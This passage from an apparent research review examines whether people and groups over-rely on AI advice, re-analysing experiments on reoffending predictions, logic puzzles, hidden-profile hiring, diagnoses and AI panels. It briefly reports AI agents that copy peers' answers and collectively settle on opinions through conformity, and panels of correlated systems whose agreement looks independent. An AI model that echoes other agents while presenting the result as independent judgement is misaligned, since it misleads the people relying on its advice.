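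A firm objection could have the opposite effect. In the group whose first message called the case a toss-up, a second member disagreed with the AI because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first was as a juvenile. The others accepted this at once. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the AI when members' opinions are all weak and conflict, and reject it when someone disagrees strongly. They give examples but did not test the conjecture. Some groups never mentioned the AI, though it may still have influenced what their members thought.

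### How much voting could explain

Some of the groups' extra reliance could come from voting alone. Chiang and colleagues did not compare their result with the majority rule for three independent members, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, but their averages allow a rough calculation. The table's figures for a majority of three and its pilot figures for correct and wrong advice come from that calculation.

| Advice | People without AI (pilot) | Individuals with AI | Majority of three such individuals | Groups with AI |
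|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| Wrong | 44% | 53% | 54% | 68% |
| All | 42% | 60% | 65% | 73% |

Voting would produce about half of the increase from individuals to groups in following correct advice. It would produce almost none of the increase for wrong advice, because individuals followed wrong advice only slightly more than half the time. With voting, the predicted over-reliance is about 0.54, but the observed figure was 0.68.

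One caveat to this calculation is that nearly half of the groups were pairs, which have no majority when their members disagree. If pairs settled their disagreements in the AI's favour half the time, they would follow wrong advice as often as individuals do, and the prediction for all 92 groups would still be about 54%.

Defendants may also differ in ways the averages don't show. Even so, if individuals follow wrong advice 53% of the time on average, a majority of three would follow it at most about 60% of the time, however the individual rate varies across cases. It would reach that maximum if members followed the advice 75% of the time on some cases and never on the others.

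Sampling error is a more serious problem. With about 90 individuals and 90 groups, the true difference in over-reliance could plausibly be between 5 and 25 points. Voting therefore probably explains little of the groups' over-reliance, but it is uncertain how much remains to be explained. A researcher could narrow this down by using the raw data to pool the individuals' votes on each defendant. All the defendants came from a set of 30, so about 19 of the individuals judged each one.

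Using the AI as a tiebreaker could account for the remainder. If three members each follow wrong advice 53% of the time, then in about 35% of cases two will reject the advice and one will follow it. Group over-reliance would reach 68% if the two switched to the AI's advice in roughly four out of ten of those cases. But a cascade or double counting could produce the same total. Chiang and colleagues did not ask members for a private answer before the discussion, so we cannot tell from their results which of these happened.

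### Logic puzzles and better use of wrong advice

In at least one experiment, groups did not over-rely on AI more than people working alone. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 logic puzzles, such as finding the pair of numbers that breaks a pattern. Twenty-two students worked alone with an AI, and others worked face to face in groups of four. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics fit seven. The simulated AI offered an answer and an explanation, and it was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles (68%). The researchers had it answer the first nine correctly so that participants would come to trust it.

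All the students first answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence. Those working individually then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. Some groups also saw the AI's answer at this point and discussed it for two minutes. The other groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a joint answer before they saw the AI's advice, then had one more minute to make a final decision.

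Natali and colleagues measured automation bias as cases in which someone answered correctly at first, saw wrong AI advice, and then gave a wrong final answer. This is close to the stricter definition of over-reliance. Automation bias was significantly lower in groups than among individuals, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Group members also reported significantly more trust in AI after the session, so their lower automation bias did not come from distrust.

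The groups also finished with more correct answers than the individuals. Groups that saw the AI's advice before discussing the puzzle were right 79% of the time, and those that discussed the puzzle first were right 75% of the time. Individuals were right 69% of the time, hardly better than the AI itself.

In Natali and colleagues' experiment, some groups discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's advice. Combining their members' private answers would have given 38 errors on 76 puzzles. Discussion reduced these to 32, and seeing the AI's advice, with another minute to talk, reduced them to 19. Most of the improvement came after the AI's answer appeared, which makes doubtful the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance.

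The evidence on automation bias is also limited. Seven groups saw six wrong answers each, which gives at most 42 decisions, and the measure excludes those in which the group was wrong at first. Also, an individual's first answer was one person's opinion, while a group's was either a joint decision or a combination of four private answers. A group that started out right usually had several members who were right, so wrong advice had to mislead more people to change the group's answer. Groups could therefore show less automation bias even if each member was as easily misled as a student working alone.

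The order of discussion and advice seemed to matter. Groups that talked first had lower automation bias than groups that saw the advice first, but they also kept more of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that agreeing early made these groups less willing to change their minds. They also point out that these groups had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two. With three groups in one version and four in the other, the difference of four percentage points in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

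### Teams whose members hold different facts

In the puzzle and reoffending experiments, every member had the same information about the case, but specialists in a hospital often don't. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with a hidden-profile task, in which each member's own facts favour a wrong option and only the combined facts reveal the right one. Teams in earlier research often failed such tasks because they talked mostly about what everyone already knew and settled on the option most of them already preferred.

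The researchers asked 81 student teams to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Of the ten facts about each candidate, seven were favourable for the best candidate and four for each of the others, and the rest were unfavourable. All members of a team knew 16 of the 40 facts, and only one member knew each of the other 24. The shared facts made the best candidate look weak.

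There were three kinds of team:

- In 25 teams, three people worked without AI.
- In 28 teams, three people could consult a chatbot that had the complete file and recommended the best candidate.
- In 28 teams, two people could consult a chatbot that had only the facts a third member would have had, and that recommended a wrong candidate.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and nobody told the teams how much of the file it had. Teams accepted its recommendation 79% of the time when it had the complete file and 41% when it had only part. They therefore told good advice from bad far better than the groups in the COMPAS experiment, which followed 76% of correct predictions and 68% of wrong ones. The comparison is loose because the pilot task had four options and each team made a single decision.

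Rejecting the wrong recommendation did little to improve accuracy. Teams with the fully informed chatbot chose the best candidate 68% of the time, compared with 29% for teams with the partly informed one and 28% for teams without AI, which is close to chance. Most of the teams that rejected the wrong advice chose another wrong candidate. When there are more than two options, a team can therefore avoid over-relying on AI and still decide poorly. With the partly informed chatbot, all eight teams that chose the best candidate included someone who had preferred that candidate from the start.

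Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams resisted the partly informed chatbot because members could not confirm everything it told them. When the chatbot had the complete file, at least one member already knew each fact it listed. When it had only part of the file, some of its facts were new to everyone, so nobody could vouch for them, even though they were true and the team needed them. Teams questioned this chatbot more often and trusted it less than the fully informed version (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale). They discussed its unique facts at length but still failed to combine them with their own.

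This explanation is plausible, but the partly informed chatbot also gave wrong advice and worked with teams of two instead of three, and either difference could have affected trust. No participants used the chatbot on their own, so the experiment cannot show whether working in a team raised or lowered reliance.

The finding is still relevant to tumour boards. If an AI summary includes a test result that none of the specialists has seen, they may disregard it because no one has confirmed it, even when it is correct and important. They can check it in the patient's record, whereas the students had no equivalent way to check.

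### Influence on teams that distrust the AI

An AI can affect a discussion even when the team does not trust it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 20 teams of three or four people solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests over video calls. At fixed intervals, a voice assistant with a human or robotic voice played recorded messages that were either useful hints or misleading and irrelevant remarks. The researchers tracked what the teams called the objects in the puzzle. For example, they counted it as influence if a team switched from "diamonds" to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", provided that the team's words for other objects did not change in the same way.

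Teams began using the assistant's terms for the central parts of the puzzle. The share of mentions of these parts that used the assistant's term rose by 6 percentage points overall. The rise was 15 points when the assistant gave useful hints in a human voice, and about zero when it gave useless messages in a robotic voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. Yet they generally did not trust it, and 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team.

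Riedl and colleagues conclude that this influence works without people's awareness and does not depend on trust. They note that teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its words for central parts of the puzzle but adopted its words for minor ones. However, use of the assistant's terms for minor objects rose by about 11 points in those teams and fell by 16 points in teams with a helpful assistant, which complicates the finding. Only five teams worked with each version of the assistant, so these details may not be reliable.

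In a second experiment, 97 people worked alone with ChatGPT on replies to customer complaints. Some used a version that favoured warm, empathic wording, and others used a formal version. When another person interviewed them afterwards, without the AI, they reused slightly more words from their own version than from the other, at 3.00 against 2.79 words per utterance.

Both experiments suggest that agreement rates miss part of an AI's effect on a group, though neither measured reliance, because using a machine's vocabulary is different from following its recommendation. Suppose an AI dashboard describes a business loan as a "seasonal cash-flow problem". The credit committee could reject the AI's recommendation to lend and still spend the meeting on the borrower's cash flow, without asking whether demand for its product has collapsed. An agreement rate would count this as a case in which the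 committee did not rely on the AI.

People in a group may not realise that one of its members is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 people in three-member online teams, some of which secretly included one or two AI teammates. Participants had limited ability to identify the AIs. Supportive AI teammates improved the quality of discussion, while contrarian ones lowered it and made members feel less safe to speak up. This is a risk for procedures that have an AI play devil's advocate. The experiment measured how teams worked together and did not test whether groups follow AI advice more than individuals do.

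### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The three experiments in which groups received a recommendation and then made a joint decision differ in many ways at once.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues | Zercher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Solving logic puzzles | Choosing a pilot |
| Can members check an answer during the discussion? | No | Often | Partly, by combining their facts |
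| AI advice | Right on 57% of cases | Right on 68% of cases | Right or wrong, depending on the chatbot's information |
| Private answer before the advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discussion | Anonymous chat | Face to face | Face to face |
| Comparison with individuals using AI | Yes | Yes | No |

Part of the conflict may come from voting, which strengthens whichever way members already lean. Individuals in the COMPAS experiment followed wrong advice slightly more than half the time. If students in the puzzle experiment gave up a right answer for wrong advice less than half the time, as seems likely, then groups would do so less often even if their members' view of the AI stayed the same. The measures also differed, as Chiang and colleagues counted every match with wrong advice, while Natali and colleagues counted only the cases in which wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one.

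Whether group members can verify an answer is a promising explanation for the rest. Research on group problem solving has long found that one member with the right answer can often persuade the others when the answer is easy to demonstrate, and less often when it depends on judgement. A student who sees the rule behind a number puzzle can show why the AI is wrong, but nobody in a chatroom can show whether a defendant will reoffend. However, the puzzle groups that discussed first corrected only six of 38 errors before they saw the AI's advice, so members either had not found the answer or could not demonstrate it in one minute.

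Differences in the AI's accuracy explain less. In the puzzle experiment, the AI was right more often and began with a long run of correct answers, both of which should have encouraged reliance. Participants in the COMPAS experiment had seen the tool fail on three of eight practice cases. If accuracy and early experience were decisive, the puzzle groups should have been the ones to over-rely.

The consensus rule could have a large effect on how often groups follow wrong AI advice. Chiang and colleagues required every member to choose the same option, which gave groups a reason to let the AI settle disagreements. If three members each independently follow wrong advice 53% of the time, their group would follow it 15% of the time when accepting it takes a unanimous vote and 90% of the time when rejecting it does. Natali and colleagues also required the puzzle groups to give a single answer, but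 do not specify how members should settle disagreements. None of these experiments compared different consensus rules.

Asking members to answer privately first might protect groups by giving each member an opinion to defend. Natali and colleagues did this, but Chiang and colleagues did not, and they list the omission among the limits on how far their result applies. The puzzle experiment cannot show how much the private answers helped, because every participant gave one. The effects of group size and of meeting face to face are also untested, because no experiment varied either while keeping the task the same.

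Credit decisions most resemble the COMPAS task, because nobody at the meeting can check whether a borrower will repay. Chiang and colleagues list loan approval among the tasks their findings are most likely to apply to. Members of a tumour board can check whether the AI overlooked a patient's kidney disease, but not whether the cancer will return. They also have ranks and a shared history, which the groups in these experiments lacked.

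A direct test would give the same groups and individuals some cases they could check and some they could not. The advice would be equally accurate in both kinds of case, and the rule for settling disagreements would stay the same.

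## Experiments on one person who sees what colleagues or several AI systems advise

In a live discussion, team members react to the AI and to one another at the same time, so it is hard to tell which reaction changed the decision. Some experiments avoid this problem by having one person decide alone after seeing the opinions of other people or AI systems on a screen. Researchers can then replace a human adviser with an AI, or add a dissenter, and see how that change alone affects the decision.

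A drawback of these experiments is that there is no discussion, and nobody will remember the next day who objected. Some real work is similar, though. For example, a credit committee member may see on a dashboard that three colleagues have approved a loan, but not see their reasons. Researchers have also shown intensive-care doctors the doses their peers chose, but the experiments below tested lay people, nearly all of them recruited online.

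### Human and AI advisers with equal accuracy

The diagnosis experiment by Zhong and colleagues was the first of two studies. Its 60 participants each judged whether each of 52 fictitious patients had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the colon. Participants earned 2 pence for each correct diagnosis and another 3 pence if their stated confidence was within five points of the true probability.

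In one trial, the patient's record shows that an AI clinician diagnosed appendicitis and a human clinician diagnosed diverticulitis. A nurse then reports abdominal pain, which points to diverticulitis. Each signal is right two times in three, so each doubles the odds of the disease it favours. The two diagnoses cancel out, and the symptom leaves odds of 2:1 for diverticulitis. A participant who reasons correctly therefore chooses diverticulitis and reports 67% confidence.

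Because odds multiply, their logarithms add up, and each kind of signal can have its own weight:

ln(odds of a disease) = bias + *w*(own) × *S*(own) + *w*(human) × *S*(human) + *w*(AI) × *S*(AI)

Each *S* is a sum over the signals of that kind. A signal adds ln 2 (about 0.69) if it points to the disease and subtracts the same amount if it points to the other one. Someone who follows probability theory exactly has no bias and gives every signal a weight of 1. A weight above 1 means a signal moves the person's confidence more than it should.

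Zhong and colleagues fitted this model to the participants' confidence. The symptom, which was the participants' own information, had a weight of 1.41, human advice had 1.00 and AI advice had 0.87. All three differences between these weights were statistically significant. In the trial above, the weights give 0.69 × (1.41 + 1.00 − 0.87) = 1.07, which means odds of 2.9:1 and 74% confidence in diverticulitis. If the human and the AI swapped diagnoses, confidence would be 71%. (Both figures leave out a slight general preference for appendicitis.)

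Participants gave two independent opinions too little weight against their own information, which is the reverse of double counting. When two AI clinicians contradict the symptom, their diagnosis is 67% likely to be right, but participants' weights imply only 56% confidence in it. The implied confidence is 60% when the two clinicians are human.

When the evidence made a diagnosis 89% likely, participants' average confidence in it was only 80%, so the weight of 1.00 does not show that they used human advice perfectly. Log odds rise steeply near certainty, so participants who answered close to 100% probably raised all three weights. The weights also varied widely across participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 for human advice and 0.7 for AI advice, several times the average gap of 0.14 between the two weights.

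The participants' choices showed a similar preference for human advisers. They chose the diagnosis that fitted the symptom 84% of the time when human advisers supported it and 78% when AI advisers did. The table breaks this down by how likely the diagnosis was, given all the evidence.

| Probability of the symptom's diagnosis | Advisers | Chosen with human support | Chosen with AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
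| 50% | One for, two of the other kind against | 69% | 57% |
| 67% | One for, one of the other kind against | 87% | 81% |
| 80% | Two for, one of the other kind against | 91% | 85% |
| 89% | Two for, none against | 89% | 89% |

The differences at 50% and 80% were significant. Zhong and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference in the last row to a ceiling effect, because most participants were already nearly certain. But the last row is also the only one without a disagreement between a human and an AI. The preference for humans may therefore appear mainly when the two contradict each other, as when a surgeon on a tumour board disputes the AI's recommendation.

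### What the extra weight on human advice means

Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence, but participants would have behaved the same way if they had privately assumed the AI was two percentage points less accurate than stated. Advice from an AI clinician that is right 67% of the time, when given a weight of 0.87, affects confidence as much as fully weighted advice from one that is right 65% of the time.

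Another reason for caution is that participants treated the symptom as if it were right 73% of the time, although a symptom cannot approve or disapprove of anyone. People evidently weight equally accurate signals differently for reasons other than wanting approval, and some of those reasons could also apply to human and AI advice.

Zhong and colleagues raise the possibility that participants also regarded several AI clinicians as copies of one program. Someone who counted the second AI's diagnosis as partly a repeat of the first would give AI advice less weight on average. That would have been a mistake in this experiment, because the instructions described every clinician's information as independent, but it would often be sensible in a hospital.

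The statistical test used by Zhong and colleagues could rule out only a large difference, of 0.85 standard deviations or more, between the informational influence of humans and AI. They accept that small or medium differences remain possible, so the test gives only limited support to the claim that the two had the same influence.

A follow-up experiment could ask participants how accurate they believed each adviser to be, and tell half of them that the advisers would see their decisions. If participants give human advisers extra weight because they want approval, that extra weight should be larger in the half who were told this. If it comes from beliefs about accuracy, it should disappear once the analysis uses participants' own accuracy estimates.

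### Advisers with different accuracy

In their second study, Zhong and colleagues varied how accurate the advisers were and showed each adviser's accuracy in a bar chart in every trial. Fifty online participants each judged 72 cases. Three advisers of one kind always faced one of the other, so participants had to weigh the number of advisers against their accuracy.

In one case, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, diagnosed diverticulitis. A human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, pointed to appendicitis. Each AI diagnosis multiplies the odds of diverticulitis by 65 ÷ 35, or 1.86, so the three together multiply them by 6.4. Each of the two opposing signals divides the odds by 1.22. The final odds are 4.3 to 1, which makes diverticulitis 81% likely.

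Participants gave too little weight to all the information, with a weight of 0.72 for their own and 0.30 each for human and AI advice. In the case above, these weights imply only about 59% confidence in diverticulitis. When the evidence made one disease 99% likely, participants chose it 68% of the time, no more often than when it was 56% likely.

Participants followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter, but about 32% of the time when they were less accurate and the evidence favoured the other disease. This means they chose the likelier disease in 75% of cases when the majority backed it and in 68% when the majority opposed it. The majority's influence was therefore fairly small, although the strength of the evidence may also have differed between the two sets of cases. Whether the majority was human or AI made no difference.

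The preference for human advice seen in study one did not reappear. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figures drew attention away from who was giving the advice, or that the task was so demanding that participants used all the advice less, but they tested neither explanation. The preference may also have persisted but gone undetected. If it had shrunk in proportion to the weights, the gap would have been about 0.04, which is difficult to detect with 50 people.

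Participants did not use accuracy information well when they were shown it, which is a practical problem for shared interfaces. If a dashboard shows a credit committee four risk scores, each with its own error rate, members could respond less to strong evidence than if the dashboard combined the scores first.

### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested what happens when an AI's user also sees a second opinion on the same case. In three experiments, crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's judgement. Others also saw the judgement of another crowd worker, who had read the review without AI advice. These peers agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the condition.

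Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three conditions. With the peers who agreed most often with the AI, over-reliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations and under-reliance rose by 0.14. With those who agreed least often, over-reliance fell by 0.44 and under-reliance rose by 0.22. Accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller rise in under-reliance roughly offset the larger fall in over-reliance.

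The peers in the low-agreement condition were poor advisers. A peer who agrees with this AI on only 6 of 20 reviews must disagree with it on at least 9 that it judged correctly, so the peer can be right on at most 11. Yet participants who saw these peers' opinions were more confident in their correct decisions than those who saw only the AI's.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how a peer's agreement or disagreement on a given review changed the chance that a participant followed the AI. The table shows their estimates for the high-agreement peers, converted to probabilities for a typical participant and review.

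| Second opinion | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's disagreement with the AI made participants much less likely to follow it, but a peer's agreement did not make them more likely to. When the AI was wrong, even a peer's agreement was associated with significantly less reliance on it. This may be because participants had seen the AI and the peer disagree on other reviews and had become more sceptical of the AI in general.

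This seems to contradict Chiang and colleagues' finding that groups follow the AI more than individuals do. Part of the difference may be that those group members had all seen the AI's prediction before they spoke, so many of their opinions may have echoed it. The peers in the film-review experiments had never seen the AI's advice, so it had not influenced their disagreements. If this explanation is right, an oncologist who reads the patient's file before the AI's recommendation appears is a better check on the AI than one who has read both. The studies also differed in their tasks and in whether people discussed them, so only an experiment that varies what colleagues have seen could settle whether this explanation is correct.

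The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. The opinions were again crowd workers' judgements, but half of the participants who saw them believed that another AI model had produced them. Believing this had no significant overall effect on reliance. Second opinions again raised under-reliance in every condition, and they lowered over-reliance in all but the one where the supposed second AI usually agreed with the first. In two of the four conditions, they made participants significantly less accurate.

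The third experiment had 336 participants, and those with access to second opinions had to click a button to see one. Across everyone who had this option, the results resembled those of the earlier experiments. Lu and colleagues then compared participants who had asked for at least one opinion with similar participants who had no access to any. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

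The participants' speed is a serious reason to doubt that these results apply to professionals. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each of the 20 reviews. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, so this was far too little time to read them. Many participants must have relied largely on a glance at the text and on whatever advice they saw. A specialist who has studied a file for half an hour has much more information to weigh against a colleague's opinion.

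### Following wrong advice on easy tasks

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 1,445 crowd workers classified images with AI recommendations. Substantial proportions of participants followed the AI when it was plainly wrong, although the task was simple enough to do perfectly without help. This suggests that uncertainty doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. The set-up resembles Asch's line task, with an AI in place of the unanimous group.

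Some of this over-reliance could be inattention, because accepting a recommendation takes less effort than looking at the picture. Liel and Zalmanson argue that participants also felt normative pressure. They measured how uncomfortable participants felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the over-reliance. They attribute the pressure to the legitimacy that a workplace or society gives to an algorithm. If they are right, an AI would not need a human face or voice to exert it, which goes against the earlier research on robots and avatars that Zhong and colleagues describe.

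People may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI for reasons other than wanting its approval. Crowd workers depend on clients who can reject their work, and some may have assumed that the client would treat the AI's answer as correct. A junior credit analyst could have a similar worry about contradicting a risk score that the bank's management has endorsed. Discomfort could also reflect self-doubt, since a person who suspects she has missed something will feel uneasy disagreeing with anyone. Measuring discomfort alongside reliance cannot fully separate these explanations.

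Participants followed the AI less when they believed their decisions had a high real-life impact. This is mildly reassuring for hospitals and banks, where mistakes have obvious consequences. But clinicians and loan officers also handle long runs of routine cases, where individual decisions may not feel important.

### Panels of AI systems

A hospital or bank may soon get advice from several AI systems on the same case, so the majority opinion staff see would come from AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied such panels with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs.

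Each participant predicted either whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They judged 50 cases, first alone and then after reading each AI's prediction and a short explanation. They were correct about 64% of the time before seeing the advice, and each AI was correct on exactly 70% of the cases.

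In two of the tasks, people made slightly better decisions with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs had no significant effect on accuracy in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

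How the AIs' votes split mattered more than the number of AIs. The table shows how often participants who first disagreed with the AI or the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Panel's vote | Lead in votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
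| 4 to 1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

When one of three AIs disagreed with the other two, participants switched their answers about half as often in every task as when all three agreed. When one of five disagreed, participants sided with the majority significantly less often in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task, where they seem to have regarded the AIs as more knowledgeable.

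If the advisers were equally accurate and independent, opposing votes would cancel out and only the lead would matter. Participants would then switch equally often in the first three rows of the table, and equally often in the rows for 3 to 0 and 4 to 1. In all three tasks, however, they switched less often when the same lead came with more dissent. Visible disagreement therefore seems to discourage switching more than its value as evidence justifies. This pattern is only suggestive, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these comparisons across panel sizes and each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 participants.

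When one AI on a three-AI panel dissented, people were less likely to follow the majority, whether it was wrong or right. Participants who were right at first but faced a wrong majority gave up their correct answer in 79% of income cases if the panel was unanimous and in 40% if one AI dissented. The figures were 58% and 25% for reoffending, and 68% and 35% for dating. By the stricter definition of over-reliance, one dissenter therefore cut it about in half. When participants were wrong at first and the majority was right, they corrected themselves in 90% of income cases if the panel was unanimous and in 46% if one AI dissented.

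The AIs tended to agree on easier cases and were more accurate when they agreed, so people have good reason to follow a unanimous panel more readily. Tsuchiya and Baba used the systems' actual disagreements rather than assigning dissent at random, so some of the drop in reliance may reflect harder cases. In all three tasks, participants' accuracy rose after they saw a 4 to 1 vote, but not after a 3 to 2 vote. Their confidence fell after a 3 to 2 vote in the income and reoffending tasks.

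Participants' comments pointed to both informational and normative influence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another said that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". But average pressure ratings were low, about 1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba calculated 18 correlations between switching and either perceived pressure or the AIs' perceived intelligence. Only three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The evidence that these panels exerted normative influence is therefore weak.

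In a further study, 88 new participants received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. If human-like features make people feel social pressure from machines, these were apparently not enough.

### Agreement that spreads during a conversation

The AIs in those panels gave their advice once, but colleagues in a meeting can change sides. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three AI agents built on the language model GPT-4o. Participants discussed one factual statement and one question of values, such as a policy preference. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

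The researchers assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Majority:** All three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** One agent opposed the participant, and two supported them throughout.
- **Spreading dissent:** One agent opposed the participant at first, another joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth.

On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put the difference between this condition and the one with spreading dissent at 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations (medium to large). On questions of values, the three conditions differed little. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether groups of AI agents can put social pressure on users, in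 *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. According to Lee and Lee, participants in that experiment felt more pressure and often changed their stance when several agents agreed, and the effect was strongest with three agents.

However, Lee and Lee's measure of change counted movement in either direction, so someone who reacted against the agents and became more extreme also scored highly. When they classified how each participant's view of the factual statement changed, only 10 of the 41 people who faced a unanimous majority moved towards the agents. Seven became firmer in their view, and 24 went back and forth. With a single dissenting agent, 14 of 43 moved towards it. The larger change under a unanimous majority is therefore poor evidence that people conformed to it.

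Confidence followed a different pattern. Midway through the factual chats, participants facing a unanimous majority were more confident than those facing one dissenter, by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. By the end, participants who had watched dissent spread were also more confident than those who had faced a single dissenter, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. The same could happen on a tumour board if its members endorsed an AI recommendation one by one without giving new reasons.

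Some participants' comments showed that they considered whether the agents were independent. They became suspicious when agents sounded repetitive or switched sides without explanation. In the condition with one opposing agent, some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

### Why agreeing AI systems may not be independent

Those suspicions were reasonable, because AI systems can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Two systems may have learned from the same data, run on the same underlying model, or looked up the same document. All three chat agents ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers had decided in advance which side each would take.

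The "AIs" on each panel in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also came from a single source, a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees trained on varying samples of the same data. Each "AI" was one of these trees, a set of yes-or-no rules that leads to a prediction. The participants' average agreement with unanimous panels, split panels and all panels together implies that three trees were unanimous in roughly 55% to 65% of cases, depending on the task. Three independent systems that are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous in only 37% of cases.

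This makes unanimity weaker evidence. Suppose three such systems agree in 60% of cases, and the majority is right in half to two-thirds of the remaining cases. A unanimous panel would then be right about 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 93% if the systems were independent. Across all cases, the majority would be right 70% to 74% of the time, instead of 78%. This may help explain why participants gained so little from the extra advice.

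Systems that see one another's answers can lose even more independence. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), AI agents revising their answers during group discussions followed their peers' answers more closely than people did. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the researchers repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Some groups that settled on one opinion when they started evenly split settled on the other when enough agents supported it at the start. Whether this happened depended on the language model and the pair of opinions.

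A screen that shows only the agents' final votes would hide whether they had followed one another. Five agents could appear to have reached the same diagnosis independently when four had followed the first, as in a cascade. The experiments with panels suggest that users would respond much more strongly to this agreement than to a single opinion.

A bank or hospital could check for this before displaying several systems side by side by running each one on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often they make the same mistakes. If each of two systems is wrong on 20% of loans and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If they are instead both wrong on the same 15% of loans, the second system's agreement adds little, because it repeats three-quarters of the first one's errors.

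## Studies of clinicians and hospital teams

Most of the experiments so far tested crowd workers and students, but researchers have also studied clinicians. Some have given AI advice to individual clinicians and recorded what they did with it. Others have interviewed doctors who use AI at work, or compared AI output with the decisions of cancer teams. Studies of breast screening come closest to showing how a group of clinicians responds to AI output.

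### Individual clinicians and wrong advice

In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Of the radiologists, about 28% misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and about 28% diagnosed both correctly. Of the internal and emergency physicians, about 42% misdiagnosed both and about 17% diagnosed both correctly. These shares imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62%.

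Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two X-rays are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each X-ray, a quarter would be wrong twice and a quarter right twice, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible. A hospital therefore has little reason to think that keeping a few susceptible doctors off the team would solve the problem.

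The effect of wrong advice also varied by X-ray. It was large on two that required readers to check behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where they often miss disease. Colleagues with the same training may miss disease in the same places, so a second doctor could be least useful on the X-rays where the AI's mistake is most convincing.

Every physician in this experiment received advice on every X-ray, so it cannot show how many would have been wrong without advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recorded physicians' answers before they saw any advice. In 2023, 223 dermatologists, recruited mainly through a German professional association, judged on a sliding scale whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They then saw the AI's rating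 and could change their answer. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five images it got wrong.

| First answer | AI advice | Judgements | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 99.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 10% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 0.5% |

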